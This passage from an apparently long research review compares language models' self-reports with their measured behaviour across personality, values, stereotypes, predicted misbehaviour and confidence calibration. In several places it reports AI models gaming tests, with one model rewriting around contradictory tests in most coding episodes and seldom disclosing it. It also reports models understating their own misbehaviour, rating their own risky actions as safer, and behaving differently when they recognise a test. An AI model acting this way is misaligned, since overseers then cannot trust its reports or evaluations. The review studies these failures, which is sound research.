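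With 25 models, the study could have missed a moderate correlation on any one scale. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. But the upper limit for the average correlation is 0.18, so moderate agreement across all five scales is unlikely. The models' self-descriptions also depended on the form of the question. Some of the 300 items described a scenario and offered four possible responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07).

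Another way to test self-reports fairly is to match each statement to situations where it applies. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reworded 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from human questionnaires as claims about the advice a model gives. They then generated scenarios where a user must choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three annotators checked every scenario, leaving 2,262, and ten people chose the action they preferred in each. In one scenario, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user hasn't yet checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

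Twenty-five models rated their agreement with the statements on a 7-point scale and gave advice in the scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios on which people were divided, so that a strong social norm would not determine the advice. Every model rated its own impulsiveness below the midpoint of 4, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models with higher self-ratings on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice.

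The difference in level between self-ratings and behaviour is the weaker part of this result. The scenarios are dilemmas written to make both actions attractive, so an impulsiveness rating of 4 need not correspond to impulsive advice in 50% of them. The self-ratings also failed to rank the models correctly, and that failure doesn't depend on how ratings correspond to percentages. It is harder to excuse than the Big Five failures because each statement was about the same kind of advice that the scenarios called for.

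### Specific intentions and visible answers

Even in people, broad traits predict particular actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Intentions to do a specific thing in a specific setting predict actions much better, with correlations of about 0.47. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore repeated the comparison with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains actions by a person's intentions, attitudes, sense of control and beliefs about what others expect. A model rated how strongly it intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than how cautious it was in general.

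Eleven models completed the card game and the tasks for honesty, sycophancy and stereotyped associations. Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, based on different policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. Across 27 settings, the two versions gave about 54 pairs of scores for each model on each task. In the same-session condition, the questionnaire and the task shared one conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. In the separate-session condition, the task began in a new conversation without those answers. Neither condition included an instruction to be consistent.

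| | Same session | Separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five did no better than 0.07 on the first three tasks, even in the same session. Specific questions therefore predicted behaviour much better than broad ones, and some of the failure Han and colleagues found came from the questionnaire they used.

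The sycophancy results show why the session matters. Models gave similar self-reports in both conditions (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one condition was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). Qwen 235B's behaviour almost completely reversed (−0.96). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire acted as a prompt, and that models tended to follow a policy once they had evaluated it. On that reading, the 0.47 measures how easily a questionnaire can influence a model. The effect resembles how naming a famous experiment made gpt-oss-120B conform to a group. Users of a deployed model won't start by giving it a questionnaire, so the separate-session figures are the relevant ones for predicting what it will do.

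Those figures combine models with very different results. With the tasks pooled, only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive correlation across separate sessions, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66). Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports steadier between sessions in most cases, but did not produce a clear positive correlation in any model that had lacked one.

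The negative correlation for stereotyped associations is the result most closely related to bias. According to Kocielnik and colleagues, models make more stereotyped associations when they report a stronger intention to avoid bias, much as people's efforts to suppress a prejudice can backfire. However, the scoring may account for much of the correlation. Stereotyped responses hardly varied between sessions (a correlation of 0.98), and the researchers reversed the sign of the behavioural score to fit whichever policy the questionnaire described. A model that always endorsed avoiding stereotypes and always made the same stereotyped associations would therefore get a strong negative correlation even if its intentions had no influence on its behaviour. It is safer to conclude that the models endorsed unbiased responding but still made stereotyped associations.

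### Stated values and forced choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to language models with 23 general questions, each accompanied by several concrete situations. If p is the share of general answers that favour a principle and q is the share of concrete choices that follow it, the deviation is

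D = |q − p|

so that 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means complete reversal. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In one example, the general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. The model then has to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse or an engineer who walked into the room. A model that rejects stereotypes but writes "she" for the nurse and "he" for the engineer has departed from its stated principle. Other items are less convincing. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, which is a factual question about people rather than a question about the model's own preferences. Another is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and one of the concrete cases involves sacrificing two. Someone can accept the first trade and refuse the second without contradiction,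 so part of the measured deviation may not be inconsistency.

The requirement to pick one of two answers causes trouble of its own, which Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured in 24 models. They used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For stated preferences, models compared the values in pairs, and the share of comparisons that each value won gave a ranking. For revealed preferences, models chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas. The researchers ranked the values by their wins and losses, using the Elo system that rates chess players. Agreement between two such rankings is Spearman's rank correlation:

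ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is 16.

The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2 when both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlation also rose for most other models. A forced choice counts equally towards the ranking whether or not the model has a settled preference. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlations dropped to around zero or below. Some models stayed neutral in almost every dilemma, which left too few choices for a meaningful ranking.

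The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers are allowed. A correlation of 0.7 is good evidence that the preferences a model states when neutral answers are allowed can predict its choices when it has to choose. But the correlation leaves out the neutral answers, which models gave to between 48% and 100% of the abstract comparisons. Those answers may have been accurate self-reports. If a model's choice between privacy and truthfulness varies with the circumstances, "depends" is correct, but a ranking can't record that answer. "Depends" would also be correct if gpt-oss-120B were asked whether it is prone to anchoring, because it anchored on invented quantities but not on general-knowledge questions.

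Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking of values in its system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. This made a few small models slightly more consistent, but it made many models less consistent, including all the Claude models.

### Stereotypes that models reject when asked

Personality and values are only indirectly related to bias. Research on social groups is more directly relevant because it compares what models say about stereotypes with whether they apply them. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with GPT-4, which passed the existing tests almost perfectly. When a question invited a stereotyped guess without giving enough information, GPT-4 correctly said 98% of the time that it couldn't be answered. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such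 as that women are bad at managing people.

They then gave eight models, including GPT-4, two less obvious tests covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The word-association test is an adaptation of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys and researchers measure how much faster they are when the pairings match a stereotype. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the model instead receives a list of words and writes one of two group labels after each. If N(a, X) is the number of words of type X that received label a, the association score is

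A = N(a, X) / [N(a, X) + N(a, Y)] + N(b, Y) / [N(b, X) + N(b, Y)] − 1

where X and Y are the kinds of word that the stereotype links to groups a and b. The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no association in either direction. In one reply, GPT-4 labelled 14 school subjects. "Girl" went to five humanities or arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" to five sciences and two humanities, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

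In the decision test, the model first wrote short profiles of two people and then divided two roles between them. For example, it described a married couple, Julia and Ben, and decided who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The score is the share of decisions that disadvantage the marginalised group, so 0.5 means no bias. GPT-4 tended to assign Ben the management workshop. It was also more likely to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. Averaged over the models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes showed a bias on each test, though the effects were smaller for decisions than for word associations.

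Bai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's word associations were connected to its decisions by having it do both tests in one prompt. Each one-unit rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. Combining the tests allowed the scores to be paired, but it also let GPT-4 see its stereotyped word list while making the decision. As with sycophancy in the same session, the earlier answers may have shaped the later behaviour. It is therefore less certain that the association score predicts decisions in ordinary use.

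Much of GPT-4's bias disappeared when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no. It said that female students should study science in 91% of cases and humanities in 100%. The stereotype was stronger when it had to assign science to one student and humanities to the other. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports a similar pattern in medicine, where models gave lower priority to patients of low socioeconomic status when choosing between patients. An auditor who relied on a model's truthful statement that it would recommend a woman for a science course could therefore miss a bias that appears when a man is the alternative.

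*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same six stereotypes to test both what models endorse and what they associate. In the association test, the model filled the blanks in a sentence such as "[blank] is good as [blank] is bad" with two names from a list of ten, five from each group. In the explicit test, it read the completed stereotype with the groups named and rated its agreement on a 5-point scale. Each entry in the table gives the share of 200 trials with a stereotyped response, as a range across six models.

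| Stereotype | Association test | Agreement when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 0.73–1.00 | 0.00–0.55 |
| Gender and career or family | 0.48–0.94 | 0.00–0.38 |
| Disability | 0.49–0.91 | 0.00–0.17 |
| Age | 0.45–0.86 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Gender and science | 0.43–0.79 | 0.00–0.14 |
| Race | 0.27–0.46 | 0.00–0.01 |

The two columns have different baselines. A model that filled the blanks at random would make the stereotyped choice in 28% of trials, or in 50% if it always picked one name from each group. The race scores are therefore consistent with chance, while the gender and occupation scores are far above it.

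Agreement is much lower than association for every stereotype, but the stereotypes fall in a similar order on both tests. Five of the six models agreed with at least some stereotypes often enough for a ranking. For these five, rank correlations between the two tests, calculated from the published scores, range from roughly 0.66 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.94 for GPT-4-Turbo. Report B in the invented example earlier likewise understated every bias but ranked them well. Six stereotypes are too few for a firm conclusion, and a model that agrees with a sentence about gender and occupation may only be describing who currently does which job. Still, questionnaire answers can give useful information about which stereotypes are strongest even when agreement is far lower than association.

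Neither study tests self-reports in the strict sense, meaning statements a model makes about its own responses. A model that disagrees with a stereotype is making a claim about the world or about what is fair. It could, without contradiction, reject the idea that science is for boys and also correctly say that it would pair "physics" with "boy". Its rejection of the stereotype would then be a poor guide to its behaviour, but not a false description of that behaviour.

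### Whether "implicit" means more than indirectly measured

Psychologists call a bias implicit when it is automatic, unintended and hard to control, even in people who sincerely oppose it. Mahzarin Banaji, a psychologist who helped found the study of implicit bias in people, applies a strong form of this idea to language models. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, she argues that developers are building AI with "separate systems of thought very much like ours", one that the AI can report on and one that is less accessible.

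The strongest support for this view is that training can change how much a model agrees with stereotypes without changing its associations. When Zhao and colleagues trained two small Llama models on human preferences for harmless answers, agreement with stereotypes fell almost to zero while association scores stayed within the same range. Among Llama models without such training, larger ones agreed with stereotypes less but had higher association scores. At 405 billion parameters, the agreement score was 0.03 and the association score was about 0.72. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own responses, it also largely failed to detect the bias in them.

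But the effects of training can be explained without two systems of thought. Preference training penalises offensive statements but hardly addresses lists of words, so a model may have learned to handle only the first sort of prompt. The pattern is also less regular than it looks. The instruction-trained version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama agreed with stereotypes in about 21% of trials on average, compared with 3% for the version without that training. GPT-4 may have failed to flag its own responses because it found nothing objectionable in a word list that it had been asked to complete.

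The tests for people and for models also differ, because the human test relies on speed to limit deliberation, while a model writes its labels openly and without time pressure. The model is told to give every word one of two labels, with no neutral option, which can reasonably be read as a request for common associations. Racial associations were strongest when the labels were colour words such as "black" and "dark", which have negative meanings unconnected with people, and weaker when the labels were names. Bai and colleagues use "implicit" to describe an indirect way of measuring associations, and say the term does not imply that a process is conscious or unconscious. They add that a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

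For now, only this modest meaning has good support. The stronger one predicts that a model would be unable to report its associations even when asked directly, and perhaps that they would weaken if it reasoned before answering. Comparing questionnaire agreement with word-list results tests neither prediction. A model that assigns jobs by ethnicity treats applicants unfairly whether or not it can report the association, so the practical danger is the same under either meaning.

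### Models' ratings of bias in themselves and others

To study the bias blind spot, Bentley, Evans and Naughtin (2025), in *What social stratifications in bias blind spot can tell us*, collected bias ratings from language models and people, mainly to see whether the ratings of others depended on who the others were. Both the models and the people viewed those with less education, money and social status more negatively, the models significantly more so. People were also more blind to the likelihood of this bias in AI than in themselves.

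The result shows why a blind-spot score is hard to interpret. The score can rise because a model rates its own bias lower or because it rates the bias of the people it is compared with higher. We would need to measure the model's own decisions to tell whether it rated its own bias too low.

*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* describes a more direct test of whether models judge themselves leniently. Ten models rated the risk or quality of actions in ethical dilemmas, factual questions and computer tasks, across 4,500 samples. They saw the same action with the same information, presented either as something they had just done or as the work of another model. After being made to click a phishing link, models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. The action was identical, so the two ratings cannot both be right. This bias in judging particular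 actions is related to the blind spot, but it differs from underestimating how prone one is to anchoring or framing.

None of these studies compares models' ratings of their own susceptibility to named cognitive biases, such as anchoring, framing or escalation of commitment, with measurements of the same biases in the same models. Conclusions about such ratings therefore rest on the evidence from personality, values and stereotypes, where general self-descriptions mostly predicted behaviour poorly and specific ones did better in some models. A direct test could, for instance, combine Scopelliti and colleagues' questionnaire with the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, since both cover escalation of commitment. The two would have to run in separate conversations, and a match would be evidence of self-knowledge only if the model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour better than its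 answers in the generic-subject control did.

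## Asking models to predict their own behaviour

A predicted rate, such as 30%, is on the same scale as the measured rate, unlike a questionnaire rating. Blandfort and Pawar collected such predictions for nine behavioural evaluations, two of which concern bias. In one, a model makes yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs or parole for applicants of different ages, genders and races. The other measures sycophancy by having a user dispute the model's correct answers to exam questions. The remaining seven measure exam accuracy, reward hacking (choosing the answer that earns the most points over the one the model believes), use of forbidden tools, lying under pressure, rule-breaking as an airline's customer-service agent, handing airline customers over to a human, and misconduct such as blackmail when the model's goals are threatened.

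The study has twelve model entries. Six are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning off and once with low reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar compared fifteen prediction methods, some of which never query the model being predicted. They chose the wording and settings using development data and wrote down thirteen expected results before scoring the test data, which they did only once. Nine of the expected results held, one held in part and three failed.

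### How the scoring works

The sycophancy evaluation uses MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each subject is one condition, and its sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons when the user insists on a different option. The test data cover 23 subjects. A method predicts the rate for each one, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

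When asked how often it would change a correct answer, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0% for every subject. Its score was therefore zero, and its signed error (predicted minus measured rate) was negative in every subject where it changed any correct answers. When it was given the exact questions and the user's objections, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.20. The other models' average rate, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated more strongly with Llama's behaviour, at 0.37.

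Measurement noise limits all these correlations. With 20 correct answers and a true rate of 30%, the standard error of a measured rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 0.10. Suppose the true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 0.15. The measurement's reliability, which is the share of variance in the measured rates that comes from true differences, is then 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.10²), or about 69%. Its square root, 0.83 here, is the highest correlation possible, called the noise ceiling. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling by simulating repeated measurements, and dropped model-evaluation pairs with a reliability below 0.5. Self-predictions based on the exact questions reached a median of only 27% of the ceiling, so measurement noise explains little of their weakness.

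### The same question with the self removed

The table shows correlations with measured behaviour on the test data. The last column averages over all usable model-evaluation pairs. The two methods based on past behaviour exclude the blackmail evaluation because it had no development data.

| What the prediction is based on | Demographic bias | Sycophancy | All evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation, model asked about itself | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
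| Same description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Model's own past rates, model asked about itself | −0.16 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Same past rates, read by an outside model | −0.04 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, model asked about itself | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions, other models asked about themselves | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
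| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.24 when models saw the actual questions, but the controls show that this gain came from reading the questions, which any capable model can do, rather than from self-knowledge. Asking about AI agents in general, with the same questions shown, gave 0.28. The difference between self and generic answers was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.03. Other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35.

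The result was similar for records of past behaviour. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. Claude may be a better analyst, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's records. On five evaluations in the development data, predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.24 when a model read its own record and at 0.25 when it read another's.

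A model asked about "AI agents in general" might imagine itself and report the result, in which case the control would contain the self-knowledge it should exclude. Rewriting the instructions in the third person made no difference (0.37 for the self question and 0.38 for the generic one, on development data), though the test questions still addressed the model as "you". Comparing each model's answers with every model's behaviour gives stronger evidence against this possibility. If the models had been imagining themselves accurately, their answers should have fitted their own behaviour best. The answers correlated almost equally with the behaviour of the model that gave them (0.27) and that of the other models (0.25).

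Behaviour on these evaluations is also hard to predict by other means. Blandfort and Pawar had an auxiliary model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured what each model did in them. This correlated with behaviour on the original test at only 0.14. A weak self-report counts less against a model when direct observation in similar situations does little better, and the earlier evidence that rephrasing a bias test can change its result supports the same conclusion. But the 0.53 from other models' behaviour shows that much of the variation is predictable.

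One possible reason for generic answers is that models know little about which model they are. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, could name their family but not their tier or version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own general capability. Variengien suggests that models base their picture of themselves more on text about earlier AI systems than on their own behaviour. Telling models their name doesn't solve the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar asked six models to predict the exam accuracy of each of the six by name, predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.16 when models predicted their own and 0.15 when they predicted the others'. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3's pattern better than Llama did.

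### A shift in the flattering direction

Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, did change the level of their predictions. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models given a description of the evaluation predicted a rate 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (95% interval 0.11 to 0.19). When models saw the exact questions, the gap was 0.09. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted a rate 0.07 higher for themselves. Models therefore do not simply choose lower numbers whenever a question is about themselves.

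The pattern resembles the bias blind spot in people, but a model that rates itself lower than others may still be right about itself. On reward hacking, the self-reports were 0.02 too low on average, while the generic answers were 0.31 too high. On forbidden tools, both were too low, by 0.42 and 0.35 respectively. Across all evaluations, the generic question reduced the average signed error from −0.19 to −0.07 because overestimates cancelled underestimates, but the average size of the error rose slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27. Blandfort and Pawar recommend the generic question as the less biased one. It is useful for estimating an average over many behaviours, but its answer for a single behaviour is no closer to the truth. They also added the comparison of levels after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

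Part of the shift seems to occur because models answer "Would you?" with a statement of policy. In a follow-up on development data, 72% of individual self-reports were exactly 0. Changing only the subject of the question to a typical AI agent reduced this to 49% and produced more graded estimates. Models' denials were stronger when the question was more explicit. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted a reward-hacking rate of 0.75 from a vague description, but 0.00 when the prompt described the behaviour as choosing a wrong answer for points.

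Such denials could reflect ignorance or concealment. For sensitive topics, survey researchers sometimes ask respondents only how many items on a list apply to them, so that nobody admits to a particular one. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate of its rate. Blandfort and Pawar tried this on four evaluations, and the estimated rates correlated with behaviour at 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.10). The correlation was higher, at 0.22, when they asked which of two situations would make an action more likely, a question that also avoids asking for a damaging number. Some models may therefore withhold information that they reveal when asked to rank situations. But answers about AI agents in general also correlated with behaviour more strongly than direct self-reports did, so the information need not be about the model itself.

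### Frontier models

Blandfort and Pawar did not detect an improvement in self-report accuracy from smaller models to frontier models. On the four evaluations where they could compare the two groups, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which leaves room for a sizeable improvement. Across the twelve entries, self-report accuracy also tended to rise with exam accuracy (a correlation of 0.48, p ≈ 0.12). That correlation is large enough to take seriously, but too uncertain to establish a trend.

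When frontier models' self-predictions improved, the generic control improved too. Switching on reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's correlation by 0.19 for self-predictions from the exact questions and by 0.28 for generic answers. For GPT-5.5, the gains were 0.06 and 0.26. The models became better at working out how an AI assistant would handle a question, no matter whose behaviour they were asked to predict.

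Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, provide an independent check on newer models. Seven models answering as themselves chose an improper shortcut in 1 of 700 work dilemmas. Five of them then worked on coding tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so an honest solution would fail that test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never chosen a shortcut in the dilemmas, cheated in 86% of episodes, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Because the models' refusals in the dilemmas were almost identical, an employer could not have used them to decide which model to trust.

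The dilemmas and the coding tasks may have tested slightly different things. The instructions said that a task was accepted when all tests passed, so a model could have taken passing the tests as its real goal. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, there was no cheating in 280 further episodes. But misunderstanding doesn't explain everything, because the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases and disclosed it clearly in only 27%.

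### Training on a model's own record

If models lack a record of their own behaviour, developers could train them on one. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models for a tendency that varies in strength between them, which is to endorse a statement more often when doing so means answering "yes" rather than "no". Each training example showed a group of questions and asked how many out of 100 the model would answer "yes" to. The correct reply was the rate measured in that model before training.

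All four models became better at predicting this tendency in new categories of question, but the training also changed the tendency. Qwen2.5-72B's new predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training and at 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards, so its self-description was partly out of date. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviour changed most, but their published correlations for Llama show the opposite, at 0.74 with the old behaviour and 0.93 with the new. Such training can therefore leave a model with an outdated self-description, but does not always do so. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that explanations fitted a model's current behaviour better than its old behaviour if training also kept the behaviour close to the original. Without this constraint, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

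A change in a model's behaviour can also create a false impression of self-knowledge. After training, the correlation between Gemma 4 31B's self-reported and measured demographic bias rose by 0.41. But training also made Gemma more typical, so the average of other models became a better predictor of its bias, by 0.12. The remaining gain of 0.29 could be specific to Gemma. This remaining gain was smaller for the other three models, and none of the training produced consistent improvement on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

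In a separate experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict features of their next reply to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new categories rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reported rates and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting a single reply and reporting tendencies across many situations seem to be separate skills.

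### Evidence that models predict single replies better

This distinction may explain why some studies do find privileged access. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave four tasks to models with no special training. In one, a model had to name a particular word in its upcoming reply. In another, it had to say, without reasoning first, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. Models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

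A model can have an advantage in predicting its own behaviour because it processes the prompt with the same network that will write the reply. Blandfort and Pawar saw signs of this in their development data. When models predicted how another model, identified by name, would do on exam questions, their predictions fitted their own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). This is a kind of privileged information, but it appears even when the model isn't asked about itself. Naphade and colleagues did not ask a generic question, so their result doesn't separate this advantage from one that depends on asking for a self-report.

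Studies disagree about whether a model has an advantage over other models in identifying what influences its own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even stronger ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. When both were trained on records of one model's behaviour, the other model predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did. The two tests allow for different kinds of advantage, since training on a model's records may give another model whatever information the first already had about itself.

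Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the computation behind a single reply already contains information about that reply, but that no single computation contains the rate of a behaviour across many situations. If they are right, a model could predict its answer to one salary question that includes an anchor and still be unable to estimate how prone it is to anchoring in general.

### How far the result extends to cognitive bias

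To estimate how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it, Blandfort and Pawar calculate

share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.4 and c = 0.8, the share is 0.75. It was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy and 0.10 for reward hacking, so failure to find self-knowledge there says little. For demographic bias it was 0.76, which makes the tie between self and generic answers on that evaluation much more informative. However, five of the twelve entries dropped out of the demographic test because their measured differences between groups were too noisy.

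The study excluded nine other pairings because the model never misbehaved. GPT-5.5, for example, said it would not use forbidden tools and used none in the test conditions, but its correct denial did not count towards the score. Excluding such cases also makes understatement look more common than it was, because a model cannot understate a rate of zero. The correct denials are still poor evidence of self-knowledge, because every model in the study denied that it would use the tools, including those that did. Some frontier models may also have behaved well because they recognised a test, which the study could not check.

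The best evidence for some self-knowledge comes from the two evaluations that concern bias. When models saw the exact questions, their self-predictions still correlated with their behaviour at 0.12 overall (0.05 to 0.20) after removing what the average of other models already predicts. Most of this correlation came from demographic bias (0.15) and sycophancy (0.21). It could still reflect a good reading of the questions that the other models happened not to share. In the development data, Blandfort and Pawar checked, condition by condition, whether models that rated themselves above AI agents in general also behaved more that way than other models did. They found no overall relation, though one wording gave 0.22 for sycophancy. Some models also predicted that they would be firmest on the subjects where they gave way most.

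None of the nine evaluations measures anchoring, framing or escalation of commitment. Models differ widely on these biases, so accurate self-reports should differ widely too. The flattering shift may be smaller for these biases, because denial was strongest where a question sounded like an accusation, and a question about being swayed by an irrelevant number is unlikely to sound like one. A model could then readily report anchoring, even at about the right level, just by repeating claims about people or AI systems from its training text.

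## Stated confidence compared with accuracy

Overconfidence is the easiest bias to check against a self-report. Confidence and accuracy are both percentages, and researchers don't need matched prompts because they can check the model's answers against the correct ones. The self-report is also the biased behaviour itself, as when a model reports 92% confidence but gets 78% of its answers right.

### Four ways to score the same answers

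Let p(i) be the stated confidence in answer i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let y(i) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

G = (1/n) × Σ (p(i) − y(i))

A positive gap means overconfidence. Because overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others, many studies also report the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and average the absolute gaps across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

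The Brier score squares each difference before averaging:

B = (1/n) × Σ (p(i) − y(i))²

A lower score is better. Squaring the gap between stated confidence and the outcome penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so a wrong answer adds 0.92 to the sum at 96% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. A model gets the best expected score by stating its true estimate.

Discrimination is how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It can be measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike the calibration gap, which tests the level of stated confidence, discrimination depends only on how confidence ranks the answers.

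Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a mean stated confidence of 92% and gets 78 right. It states 96% confidence for 75 answers, of which 70 are right, and 80% for the other 25, of which 8 are right. The table compares these stated confidences with other ways of reporting confidence in the same answers.

| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% on 75 answers, 80% on 25 | +0.14 | 0.159 | 0.84 |
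| 92% on every answer | +0.14 | 0.191 | 0.50 |
| 78% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.172 | 0.50 |
| 93% on 75 answers, 32% on 25 | 0.00 | 0.101 | 0.84 |

The first model is overconfident by 14 points, but its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones well. Pairing each of the 78 right answers with each of the 22 wrong ones gives 1,716 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,190 pairs and equal confidence in 486. Counting ties as half gives (1,190 + 243)/1,716 = 0.84. Someone who learned that this model's "80%" answers are right about one time in three would know which answers to check. The model that always gives 78% confidence has no calibration gap, but its confidence doesn't help find the 22 mistakes, and its Brier score is worse than the first model's.

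### Results on current and recent models

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that five models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. People who were about as accurate as the better models overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found a smaller average gap of 9 points when they tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied widely between tests. GPT-4o was 86% confident and 36% correct on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam. OpenAI's o3 was 76% confident and 98% correct on reading comprehension.

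Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. It can arise simply because confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. A model that always reported 85% confidence would be overconfident by 25 points on a test where it scored 60%, and underconfident by 12 points on one where it scored 97%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the model.

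Michael and colleagues wanted to vary only difficulty, so they asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age. The models also stated how likely the guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers took the real probability from official US life tables. Average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the real probability was 92.0%. Stated confidence correlated with the real probability at 0.94 on average in the five models trained to reason before answering, and at 0.48 in the other six.

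Some of that high correlation may come from memory. An AI judge found clear signs of specific life-table values in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found them in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, but that model was also well calibrated on this task, so memory is not the whole explanation.

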